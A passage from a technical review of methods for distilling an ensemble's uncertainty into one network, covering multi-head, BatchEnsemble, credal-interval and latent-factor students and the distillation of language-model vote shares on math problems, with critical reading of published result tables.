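$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\frac{1+\cos(\bar\theta^{\,l},\theta^{\,l}_m)}{2}$$

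Here $\theta^{\,l}_m$ are the weights of head m in layer l, and $\bar\theta^{\,l}$ is their average over the heads. Each term is 1 if a head's weights point in the same direction as the average and ½ if they are at right angles to it. The full method, Hydra+, also trains the heads on the true labels and trains the heads' average to match the ensemble's average.

In experiments on toy data, most of the student's knowledge uncertainty came from this penalty. This is a concern because the experimenter chooses λ. The evidential methods had a similar problem, in that a penalty determined the ignorance they reported. But the heads did learn something from their members, since the student captured none of the ensemble's uncertainty when Ferianc and Rodrigues shuffled the members so that each head was no longer matched to a fixed member.

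| CIFAR-10 | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 20 | 10.92% | 4.62% |
| Dirichlet student | 11.80% | 9.70% |
| Hydra, 20 heads | 11.44% | 4.83% |
| Hydra+, 20 heads | 11.54% | 3.74% |
| Hydra+, 10 heads | 11.37% | 4.98% |
| Hydra+, 5 heads | 11.29% | 6.47% |

The Dirichlet student did not have the auxiliary images that had helped it in earlier experiments. Hydra+ was no more accurate than Hydra, but the distribution of its uncertainty estimates on altered images was much closer to the ensemble's.

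Using fewer heads slightly improved accuracy but made calibration worse. With five heads for 20 members, each head has to match four members, and its best output is their average. If the members vary independently, averages of four have a quarter of the variance of single members. A student with five heads would therefore understate the members' disagreement even if it trained perfectly.

### Members that agree on the training data

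The heads may also stay similar because members hardly disagree on images that they have fitted almost perfectly. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, showed this for eight ResNet-32s on CIFAR-10 training images. The eight networks disagreed much more on test images, but the student does not train on those. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, two members assign probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 to the correct label. Their mutual information is about 0.0002 nats, roughly 1,700 times less than that of ensemble B from the introduction. In Hydra's second phase, the heads could gain at most these 0.0002 nats by becoming different.

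Nam and colleagues used a BatchEnsemble as the student. In this design, all M subnetworks share a weight matrix W in each layer, and subnetwork j also has two short vectors, $r_j$ and $s_j$. Its own weights are

$$W_j=W\circ(r_j s_j^\top)$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, so the weight in row a and column b is multiplied by entry a of $r_j$ and entry b of $s_j$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each subnetwork adds only 1,024 numbers. Subnetwork j trains to match member j, with a small weight on the true labels.

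To expose the disagreement, Nam and colleagues changed the training images slightly. For each image x, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one member r at random, and draw a vector w with a random number between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Multiply the member's probabilities by these numbers and add up the products. Then compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image moves the prediction most strongly toward w.
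3. Scale the gradient to length 1 and take a small step η along it:

$$\tilde x=x+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\,w^\top p_r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x\,w^\top p_r(x)\rVert}$$

4. Run every member on the altered image $\tilde x$, and train each subnetwork to match its own member's prediction for it. The loss on the true label still uses the original image.

A step of only 1/255, computed using one member's gradient, greatly increased the disagreement among the members. Similar random noise did not, because most directions in the space of images hardly affect the output. The step also changes the other members' predictions, but in different directions, because the members' gradients are related but not identical.

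Disagreement among the ensemble members is not enough by itself to make the student more accurate. When Nam and colleagues instead altered the images to increase the classification error, the CIFAR-10 student reached 93.32% accuracy, compared with 93.98% for distillation on unaltered images.

### Four networks on CIFAR-100

The main experiment used an ensemble of four wide residual networks and a BatchEnsemble student with four subnetworks of the same design. The table gives the student's results on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, averaged over three runs. The baseline for the retained share is the student trained only on labels.

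| | Accuracy | Retained share | NLL | Deep ensemble equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 82.52% | | 0.661 | 4 |
| Student, labels only | 80.34% | 0% | 0.755 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.51% | 8% | 0.744 | 1.58 |
| With random noise | 80.39% | 2% | 0.761 | 1.38 |
| With perturbed inputs | 81.88% | 71% | 0.674 | 3.30 |

The deep ensemble equivalent score is the number of independently trained networks an ensemble would need to reach the student's NLL, with linear interpolation between whole numbers. In a separate test, an ensemble of three networks had an NLL of 0.677 and an ensemble of four had 0.661. The student's 0.674 is about a fifth of the way between them, which gives a score of 3.2. The published score of 3.30 is the average from three runs.

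The rise from 1.58 to 3.30 is impressive, but the score exaggerates small differences near the top. Ensembles of three and four networks differ by only 0.016 in NLL, and the score's standard deviation between runs was 0.77. The score also depends only on the quality of the average prediction, so a student whose subnetworks always agreed could score well.

On CIFAR-10, perturbing the inputs did not increase accuracy (93.98% without perturbation and 93.89% with it), but it raised the equivalent score from 2.02 to 2.49. With eight members and eight subnetworks, perturbation raised the score from 2.39 to 2.99, still far below eight.

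The gain almost disappeared on TinyImageNet. A smaller student reached 64.86% accuracy when trained on labels, 65.86% with ordinary distillation and 65.98% with perturbed inputs, while the ensemble reached 69.90%. The last improvement amounts to 12 images out of 10,000 in a single run. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot take a student beyond its capacity, but a student of the same size improved from 78.89% to 80.24% on CIFAR-100. Alternatively, the teachers may have fitted TinyImageNet less perfectly, so that ordinary training images already showed most of their disagreement. The teachers' accuracy on their training images would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it.

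On TinyImageNet, temperature scaling improved the student's probabilities about as much as perturbed inputs did, and it is a much simpler method. Perturbed inputs reduced the student's NLL from 1.782 to 1.440 before temperature scaling, while temperature scaling alone reduced the ordinary student's NLL to 1.432. On CIFAR-100, the perturbations still helped considerably after scaling, as the table shows.

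On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, without temperature scaling, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.216 with ordinary distillation to 0.104 with separate outputs, close to the ensemble's 0.096. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell only from 0.196 to 0.178, compared with 0.093 for the ensemble, and accuracy dropped by 2 points.

Nam and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 networks on photographs of house numbers. The average entropy of the student's predictions was 2.07 nats, close to the ensemble's 2.09 and much higher than the 1.23 of ordinary distillation. But its entropy on familiar images also nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.82, so higher uncertainty does not necessarily mean better detection of unfamiliar images. The subnetworks disagreed more on test images after training with perturbed inputs, but Nam and colleagues did not test whether the student disagreed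 on the same images as the ensemble, or whether its mutual information could be used to detect unfamiliar ones.

### What the extra outputs cost

The following table gives each student's size and computation as multiples of one ensemble member's. Both would be 1 for a mean-distilled student with the same architecture as a member.

| | Members copied | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra on MNIST | 50 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
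| Hydra on CIFAR-10 | 50 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| Hydra+ on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

In Hydra's CIFAR-10 student, replacing one head with 50 added about 3.68 million parameters, or 75,000 per added head. The 50 separate heads together hold about 95% of the student's 3.95 million parameters and account for about 87% of its computation. These figures are hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' description of the extra parameters as a slight increase. The student is one network in the sense that it trains as a unit and computes the shared early layers once.

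An ordinary ensemble of six ResNet-20s would need slightly less computation than this student and less than half the parameters. Since a few members usually give most of an ensemble's gain, the small ensemble could well be the better choice. Neither Tran and colleagues nor Ferianc and Rodrigues make this comparison.

BatchEnsemble, by contrast, saves memory but not computation. Its subnetworks share nearly all their weights, but each one computes every layer differently, so the student has to run once per subnetwork. On CIFAR-10, a student with eight subnetworks needed eight runs to reach an NLL that about three ordinary networks could match with three. Such a student makes sense when memory is scarce, since on CIFAR-100 it stored 36.6 million parameters, compared with 146.2 million for the ensemble.

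The same team also tried MIMO (multi-input multi-output), a design that needs only one forward pass. The network takes several images at once and gives a separate prediction for each. At test time the same image fills every input, so the predictions act as an ensemble. With three members as teachers, ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.63% to 80.75%, and distillation with perturbed inputs raised it to 81.17%. The ensemble reached 82.43%, so the student retained 30% of the gain with almost no extra computation. This result comes from a single run. Fathullah and Gales (2022) point out in *Self-Distribution Distillation* that the additional input and output layers can become very large when there are many classes.

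Nam and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation further by giving up the separate outputs after training. They trained the student as a BatchEnsemble, then averaged the products $r_j s_j^\top$ into a single set of weights. This works because every entry of the vectors starts at 1 and a penalty keeps it close to 1, so the subnetworks stay close together. They also changed the perturbations to find images on which the members disagree but the student's subnetworks do not. The finished student is a single network that takes no more computation to run than one ensemble member. But it can no longer represent disagreement, and the separate outputs used in training serve only to improve its average prediction.

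The value of separate outputs depends on the ensemble. Fathullah and Gales argue that distilling diversity is useful only when the members disagree and are not overconfident. If the members agree only on the training images, perturbing the inputs is a partial remedy. If they also agree on the inputs the student will receive in use, mean distillation is enough because there is no disagreement to preserve.

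Fathullah and Gales train a single network without a separate ensemble. During training, the network multiplies its last internal features by random noise several times to produce several predictions, and it learns a Dirichlet distribution that describes their spread. Training takes little more computation than for an ordinary network, and each prediction afterward takes only one run. However, the noisy predictions all come from one set of weights, so their spread shows how sensitive the network is to noise, not how much the predictions of separately trained networks would differ.

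### How much the outputs can share

Recent studies of networks with shared weights do not distill an ensemble, but they help show when sharing removes disagreement. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) compares heads on a shared body with fully separate networks that predict the properties of atomic structures. Each head trained on a different but overlapping 80% of the data. Averaging the separate networks consistently gave smaller errors than using any one of them. Averaging the heads made little difference at any training set size. The paper attributes the separate networks' advantage to their larger number of parameters. But averaging helps only when errors differ, so most of the heads' errors probably came from the shared body.

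A shared body does not necessarily have this effect. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that heads on the same body are statistically independent if the network is infinitely wide and does not learn features. The fixed-feature models that Allen-Zhu and Li tested use the same idealization. In real networks, the body learns features, and every head depends on them.

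Training the members separately before sharing weights may help. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) builds each member by removing a different set of attention heads from a transformer. (Attention heads combine information from different positions in the input and are distinct from Hydra's output heads.) The method trains the members separately, then merges their other large layers. Merging hardly changed the results. NLL stayed at 0.74, and the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs was 86.29% with merged layers and 86.26% without. The members' differences came mainly from the attention heads, which stayed separate, so merging the other layers removed little of the disagreement.

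## Probability intervals and latent factors in place of the Dirichlet

A Dirichlet student often overstates how much the members disagree, and a student with separate outputs is larger or slower. Three other methods keep a single small network but have it predict a normal distribution over the members' outputs, an interval for each class's probability, or a random function from which one can draw new ensemble members.

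### A normal distribution over the members' outputs

Lindqvist and colleagues treat the numbers that each member outputs as data. In classification these can be logits. In regression they can be the mean and variance of a bell curve. If $z_m$ is the output of member m and v is the distribution that the student predicts for such outputs, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1M\sum_m\log v(z_m)$$

The Dirichlet student is the special case in which each $z_m$ is a probability vector and v is a Dirichlet.

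Suppose one member predicts a mean of 10 and another a mean of 20, both with a variance of 1. The total variance is 26, the sum of the average of the members' variances (1, the data uncertainty) and the variance of their means (25, the knowledge uncertainty). A mean-distilled student can output only a mean of 15 and a variance of 26. The student here outputs a normal distribution over the mean, centered at 15 with a standard deviation of 5, and another over the variance parameter. It therefore keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate but loses the separate peaks at 10 and 20.

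In a toy example, ten networks learned a noisy sine curve on inputs between −3 and 3, and the student learned their outputs on inputs between −5 and 5. The student reproduced the networks' growing disagreement outside the original range, but this is an easy test of unfamiliar inputs because its transfer set included them.

On five small regression datasets, the student's average error was close to the ensemble's, but its NLL was higher on all five. On the yacht hull dataset, the student's NLL was 4.30 and the ensemble's was 3.41, a gap several times the reported uncertainty.

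For CIFAR-10, the student predicted a separate normal distribution for each of nine logits, measured relative to the tenth. It was slightly less accurate than both the ensemble of ten and a mean-distilled student. On corrupted photographs, its ECE was about as good as the ensemble's, but a Dirichlet student also did well, so replacing the Dirichlet with normal distributions brought no clear gain.

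### Intervals from an ensemble

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of them. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) builds one from an ensemble. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives form an interval, and the set contains every distribution that stays within these intervals. In the paper's example, three members disagree about the weather. The last two rows below follow from the paper's formulas.

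| | Rain | Sun | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third member | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Interval | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Interval length | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intersection probability | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.3875 |

The intersection probability turns the intervals into a single prediction by going the same fraction β of the way up each one:

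$$p^*_k=\underline p_k+\beta\,(\overline p_k-\underline p_k),\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\sum_k\underline p_k}{\sum_k(\overline p_k-\underline p_k)}$$

Here the lower bounds add up to 0.4 and the lengths to 1.6, so β = 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375. The result is close to the members' mean of (0.333, 0.300, 0.367), but the two can lead to different labels. In a two-class problem where four members give a class 0.7 and a fifth gives it 0.1, the mean is 0.58 but the intersection probability is 0.40, so the fifth member alone reverses the prediction.

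Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, and data uncertainty is the lowest. In the weather example, the set includes the uniform distribution, so the highest entropy is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. The lowest is 0.802 nats, which is the entropy of the third member's prediction, among others. The difference, 0.297 nats, is the credal measure of knowledge uncertainty. The ensemble's mutual information is 0.244 nats. The credal measure is never less than the mutual information, because the set contains the mean prediction and every member's prediction.

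### The credal student

In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, most of the same team trained a single network to predict these intervals. For C classes it has 2C + 1 outputs, namely the intersection probabilities, the interval lengths $\Delta_k$ and β. In the weather example, the seven targets are the last two rows of the table and 0.375. The loss for one input, with S marking the student's outputs, is

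$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k p^*_k\log p^*_{S,k}+\sum_k(\Delta_k-\Delta_{S,k})^2+(\beta-\beta_S)^2$$

The student's lower bound for class k is then $p^*_{S,k}-\beta_S\Delta_{S,k}$ and its upper bound is $p^*_{S,k}+(1-\beta_S)\Delta_{S,k}$, both cut off at 0 and 1.

Training uses a temperature of 2.5, which makes the intervals much wider on familiar images. For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 to the correct class in a two-class problem, the interval's length is 0.0009 before softening and 0.035 after. The wider intervals probably help the student learn where the members differ, and a temperature of 2.5 gave better detection of unfamiliar images than 1, 5 or 10. But the temperature divides only the student's class logits, not its outputs for length and β. A student run at temperature 1 after training therefore combines sharp probabilities with lengths learned from softened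 ones, so its intervals are not literally the range of the members' predictions.

Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, formed 15 different ensembles of five, and distilled each ensemble into one student of every type. The AUROC measures how well each model's uncertainty separates photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images, using either total or knowledge uncertainty, whichever worked better for that model.

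| | Single | Ensemble | Mean | Dirichlet | Credal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: accuracy | 91.79% | 93.52% | 92.18% | 91.13% | 92.23% |
| VGG-16: ECE | 6.39% | 1.46% | 6.85% | 3.84% | 6.71% |
| VGG-16: AUROC | 89.4 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-18: accuracy | 92.03% | 93.37% | 92.87% | 92.95% | 92.93% |
| ResNet-18: ECE | 5.88% | 1.84% | 4.89% | 2.75% | 4.82% |
| ResNet-18: AUROC | 87.6 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
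| ResNet-50: accuracy | 91.60% | 93.40% | 92.02% | 80.38% | 91.77% |
| ResNet-50: ECE | 5.81% | 1.32% | 6.64% | 10.79% | 6.34% |
| ResNet-50: AUROC | 93.6 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 96.7 |

Across the three architectures, the credal student kept 25%, 67% and 9% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. It kept about a quarter of the improvement in ECE with ResNet-18 and none with the other two. ECE measures only the calibration of the intersection probability, so it does not show whether the intervals are reliable.

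In detection, the student outperformed its teacher in two comparisons and matched it in a third. Part of this comes from the choice of uncertainty measure, because the paper scores the ensemble with entropy and mutual information but the student with credal measures. Wang and colleagues had already applied credal measures to ensembles of five ResNet-50s on the same task. This raised the AUROC from 89.6 to 93.8 for knowledge uncertainty and from 94.8 to 95.4 for total uncertainty, without any distillation. The student's 96.7 should therefore be compared with about 95.4, and the remaining lead is roughly the size of the variation between runs.

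As the ensemble grew from 5 to 30 members, its own detection kept improving, but the credal student's showed no clear trend. This may be because an extra member can widen an interval but never narrow it, so a large ensemble's intervals depend on its most extreme members.

The same team tested the method on microscope images of lymph nodes, which the networks classified as tumor or not. The unfamiliar images came from hospitals that used other brands of scanner. The score is the average accuracy as the model rejects more of its most uncertain predictions. When predictions were ranked by total uncertainty, the student scored 97.12% on the unfamiliar scanners and the ensemble scored 96.61%. On familiar scanners their scores were nearly equal (97.67% and 97.65%). The comparison did not include a mean-distilled student, so it is unclear whether the intervals were responsible for the student's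 higher score on unfamiliar scanners.

Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 2.26 seconds with the credal student, 2.22 with a Dirichlet student and 11.1 with the ensemble. Finding the highest and lowest entropy requires solving a small optimization problem for each image, which adds little time with ten classes. For problems with more classes, Wang and colleagues merge all but the most likely classes into one. Each epoch of distillation took as long as an epoch of training for all five ensemble members together.

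Nobody has yet shown that the credal student works with 100 or 1,000 classes. Its developers warn that most intervals would then lie very close to zero, which could destabilize the squared-error terms.

### An ensemble as draws from a random function

Intervals and Dirichlets describe each input separately. They do not record that the member with the highest prediction on one input also had the lowest on another. In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) keep such connections by treating each member as a random draw of a whole function. For regression, member i is

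$$f_i(x)=\mu(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{q}\Phi_k(x)\,z_{ik}$$

The student network outputs the mean μ(x) and q loadings $\Phi_k(x)$. Each ensemble member i has q latent factors $z_{ik}$, which stay the same for every input. They are modeled as draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose there is one factor, z, and the student outputs a mean of 15 and a loading of 5 for one input, and a mean of 3 and a loading of −0.2 for another. A member with z = 1 then predicts 20 for the first input and 2.8 for the second, and a member with z = −1 predicts 10 and 3.2.

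The factors are unknown, so training alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization. The first step estimates each member's factors from its predictions on the transfer set. With one factor and a noise variance σ², the estimate is

$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_j\Phi(x_j)\,\bigl(f_i(x_j)-\mu(x_j)\bigr)}{\sigma^2+\sum_j\Phi(x_j)^2}$$

For the member that predicts 20 and 2.8, with σ² = 1, the estimate is 25.04 ÷ 26.04 = 0.96. The calculation also gives its uncertainty. The second step adjusts the network's weights so that the means and loadings fit the members better, averaging over that uncertainty.

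The procedure can get stuck in a poor solution. Park and colleagues therefore begin by fitting the factors and the network together, with a penalty that keeps the factors close to normally distributed. In tests on house prices, starting this way gave better and much more consistent results than starting at random, except when there were very few factors.

Each member of the student ensemble is a prediction computed from a new draw of z. The network runs once per input, and each additional member requires only a few multiplications. The number of draws can differ from the number of members in the original ensemble.

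For classification, the members' outputs are logits, and the model becomes

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+L\,Z\,\Phi(x)$$

where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers with one row per class and one column per factor. The matrix L mixes the classes and is the same for all inputs. At a single input, the logits therefore have the covariance matrix $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert^2LL^\top$. The student can change how much its draws disagree from one image to the next, but not which classes they tend to confuse. At any one input, it has a single number for the size of the disagreement, just like a Dirichlet.

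### What each representation can express

All three methods can distinguish the introduction's ensemble A, whose members agree on (0.5, 0.5), from its ensemble B, whose members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). For B, the interval for each class runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the credal measure of knowledge uncertainty is 0.368 nats, exactly equal to the ensemble's mutual information. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the members' logits has a mutual information of only about 0.25 nats because, like the best-fitting Dirichlet (0.26 nats), it puts probability between the two members' predictions.

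Intervals also work well when members agree about one class but disagree about the others. If two members predict (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), the interval for the third class has zero length. A Dirichlet spreads the third class's probability along with the other two. Independent normal distributions over the logits also spread it, because they allow the first two logits to be high or low together, which never happens in this ensemble. A latent factor student can represent the first two classes moving in opposite directions, but only if L already contains that pattern.

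However, intervals do not show how many members make each prediction. Adding 98 members that predict (0.5, 0.5) to ensemble B would reduce its mutual information to 0.007 nats but leave the intervals unchanged.

*JUCAL* (2026) describes a related ambiguity with three classes. Each ensemble member may be certain of one class, with the members split evenly among the three classes, or the members may be spread over many different probability vectors. Only the first pattern shows that data uncertainty is low. If the spread reaches near-certainty in every class, the two patterns give nearly the same intervals. The paper argues that in practice both should usually count as high knowledge uncertainty, so losing the distinction may not matter much.

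### Results for the latent factor student

Park and colleagues distilled ensembles of four wide residual networks into smaller networks. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had 23.5 million parameters and the student 0.38 million. The comparison includes four separately distilled small networks, the multi-headed Hydra, and a Dirichlet student with the proxy target that Ryabinin and colleagues designed for tasks with many classes. The last three rows give the AUROC of mutual information for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

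| | Ensemble | Four small networks | Hydra | Dirichlet | Latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 94.24% | 92.87% | 93.16% | 90.92% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10: NLL | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.286 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 0.90% | 3.93% | 4.15% | 2.08% | 2.79% |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy | 81.36% | 79.29% | 77.42% | 67.62% | 79.68% |
| CIFAR-100: NLL | 0.717 | 1.041 | 1.291 | 1.236 | 0.897 |
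| CIFAR-100: ECE | 1.41% | 12.90% | 12.70% | 7.35% | 9.45% |
| TinyImageNet: accuracy | 68.74% | 57.11% | 56.80% | 51.64% | 58.34% |
| TinyImageNet: NLL | 1.281 | 1.854 | 1.750 | 2.020 | 1.674 |
| TinyImageNet: ECE | 3.22% | 13.51% | 2.75% | 2.77% | 1.92% |
| AUROC: house numbers | 94.0 | 90.9 | 71.8 | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| AUROC: CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| AUROC: TinyImageNet | 94.0 | 79.6 | 67.1 | 84.6 | 82.9 |

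The latent factor student was the most accurate of these students on all three datasets and had the lowest NLL. It also did better than four separate small networks, which need four runs. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary small network, so the share of the ensemble's gain that the student retains is unknown.

The student is clearly worse than the ensemble in several respects. On CIFAR-100 its ECE is nearly seven times as high, and on TinyImageNet it is 10 points less accurate. It detects house numbers almost as well as the ensemble, but its AUROC for TinyImageNet photographs is 11 points lower. Some of these losses must come from the student network's much smaller size rather than from the factor model.

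For regression, the same team distilled 50 small networks on each of six datasets. The latent factor student had a lower NLL than Hydra on all six. It also beat the separate small networks and a BatchEnsemble student on five datasets each. On Boston house prices, 96.1% of the true values fell inside the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals, compared with 92.4% for the latent factor student and 90.0% for Hydra. Both students therefore understated the uncertainty.

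The transfer set mattered here too. In a separate test on the house prices, the student's typical error was 3.23 when it learned from the ensemble's predictions on the ensemble's own training data, and 2.88 when it learned from predictions on new data. Blending pairs of examples increased the error in both cases, although Stanton and colleagues had found that it helped students trained on photographs.

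Park and colleagues also distilled four fine-tuned copies of the language model RoBERTa into a smaller version. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 67.1%, but ECE improved from 17.7% to 9.7% because the ensemble was badly overconfident. On two other language tasks, the student was worse than the ensemble on both measures.

### Do the gains over Dirichlet students hold?

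The gain in accuracy is fairly consistent, but it may have little to do with the Dirichlet's shape. The Dirichlet student in the latent factor study reached only 67.6% on CIFAR-100, about 10 points below every other student in the table. In the original experiments by Malinin and colleagues, Dirichlet students were as accurate as mean-distilled ones on that dataset, and Ryabinin and colleagues found the same with the proxy target on ImageNet. In the credal study, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 Dirichlet students varied by 6 points between runs, and it averaged only 61% without the special temperature schedule. These results show that Dirichlet students are hard to train, and a better-tuned one might have closed much of the gap.

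The Dirichlet was usually better calibrated. It had a lower ECE than the credal student with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and a lower ECE than the latent factor student on both CIFAR datasets. The exceptions are the failed ResNet-50 students and TinyImageNet.

How well the students detect unfamiliar images depends on the source of those images. Both new methods beat the Dirichlet on house numbers, though the credal student led by only a point with ResNet-18. The Dirichlet scored slightly higher than the latent factor student on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs, but the difference was within measurement uncertainty. Neither study gave its Dirichlet students the auxiliary images that had helped Malinin and colleagues' students most.

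A benchmark of full ensembles and single networks also suggests that the choice of representation is secondary. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best methods for rejecting likely mistakes included both credal sets and distributions over probability vectors, and they concluded that how one builds the ensemble matters more than how one describes its spread. Both kinds of method were also among the best at detecting images from very different sources. Dirichlet-type networks trained on labels were among the worst at both tasks, but they are not distilled from an ensemble.

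Hofman and colleagues also checked whether credal sets contain the truth, using CIFAR-10 images that many people had labeled. They treated the shares of people choosing each label as the true probabilities. Methods whose sets contained these probabilities more often also produced larger, less informative sets. An interval between the lowest and highest of five predictions is not guaranteed to contain the true probability, and a student that copies the interval cannot add that guarantee.

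## A language model's sampled answers distilled into one pass

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so it can output a probability for each one. A language model solving a math problem has no such list, since its answer could be any number or formula. Majority voting avoids this problem by counting only the answers that appear in the samples, but each sample requires another run of the model. In *Dist²ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write several candidate solutions in a single response, and a small added network assigns each one a probability.

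### Vote shares as the teacher

The method assumes the vote shares are worth copying. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 10,000 math problems with eight open-weight models, drawing up to 100 reasoning traces per problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, run without its extended thinking mode.

| Samples | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 54.5% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
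| ECE | 45.5% | 16.8% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

With only one sample, the vote share is always 100%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the error rate. Twenty samples bring the ECE down to 5%, and further samples do not improve it. With 100 samples, six of the eight models had an ECE below 10%. The two smallest models, with 1 billion parameters each, had ECEs of 11.7% and 25.1%, so good calibration is not as universal as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

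Vote shares may not be the best distillation target for reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that vote shares and the confidence these models state in words both improved with more samples, but vote shares were consistently worse.

### From 20 samples to one response

Suppose the model solves the same problem 20 times. It gets 12 in eleven of the traces, 15 in five, 18 in two and 20 in two. The training example for this problem takes four steps:

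1. Group equal answers, so that 12 and 12.0 count as one. The shares are 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10.
2. Keep the K most frequent answers. With K = 3, these are 12, 15 and one of the two tied answers, say 18. A category called "others" gets the remaining 0.10.
3. For each answer kept, pick one of the traces that reached it at random, for example one of the eleven that ended in 12.
4. Join the chosen solutions into one text, with a special separator token after each, and put "others" at the end.

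The model trains on this text in the usual way, by predicting each next token. The added network reads the model's internal state at the separator and outputs K + 1 probabilities $q_k$. If $\pi_k$ are the shares from the samples, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\Bigl[-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\pi_k\log q_k\Bigr]$$

In the example, the bracketed term is lowest, at 1.14 nats, when the network outputs 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. An overconfident output of 0.97 for the first answer and 0.01 for each of the others would raise it to 2.09 nats. The weight λ starts at zero and rises early in training, so that the model first learns to write in the required format. Both parts of the loss can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

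The vote shares contain all the disagreement over answers, so the student loses only how the votes in "others" are divided among answers. With K = 2, the answers 18 and 20 would share that category, and the entropy of the target would fall from 1.14 to 1.00 nats.

The targets in the actual experiments were much coarser because Zhao and colleagues drew only three traces per training problem. They kept up to three answers, so the target for "others" was always zero. Three traces from the example problem would all agree about 18% of the time, and the target would then be 100% for that answer. A listed answer never had a target below one third, even if the model would give it only 10% of the time over many samples. Training on more problems evens out random errors but not this bias.

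### Results on math problems

The tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are harder. One baseline, "stated probabilities", prompts the untrained model to write three answers in one response and give a probability for each. The first row for each test shows how often at least one of up to three candidates was correct. For an ordinary answer, which has only one candidate, this is plain accuracy. All figures are for Qwen3-4B.

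| | Ordinary answer | Stated probabilities | Student | Three samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: correct candidate | 83.6% | 57.2% | 79.8% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| MATH-500: ECE | 16.4% | 39.9% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| MATH-500: NLL | 3.02 | 7.97 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500: tokens | 754 | 452 | 1,013 | 2,057 | not given |
| AIME: correct candidate | 16.7% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
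| AIME: ECE | 83.3% | 87.5% | 40.2% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| AIME: NLL | 15.35 | 16.89 | 11.37 | 13.84 | 8.85 |
| AIME: tokens | 2,320 | 1,351 | 1,917 | 7,694 | not given |

The student kept 56% of the improvement in ECE from 100 samples on MATH-500 and 68% on AIME. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the shares were 66% and 75%. These shares make the student look better than it is, because they are measured against an ordinary answer, which counts as 100% confident and is therefore easy to beat. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 84% would have an ECE close to zero on MATH-500 even if it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC would show whether the student can tell them apart, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one. The student's calibration is slightly better than that of three samples, the number it trained on.

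Distillation reduced accuracy. On MATH-500, the student's three candidates together included the correct answer less often than a single ordinary answer was right. The study does not report how often the student's most probable candidate was right, but the rate cannot be more than 79.8%. On AIME, the student's three candidates solved 11 problems, compared with 10 for the single ordinary answer and 28 for the 100 samples.

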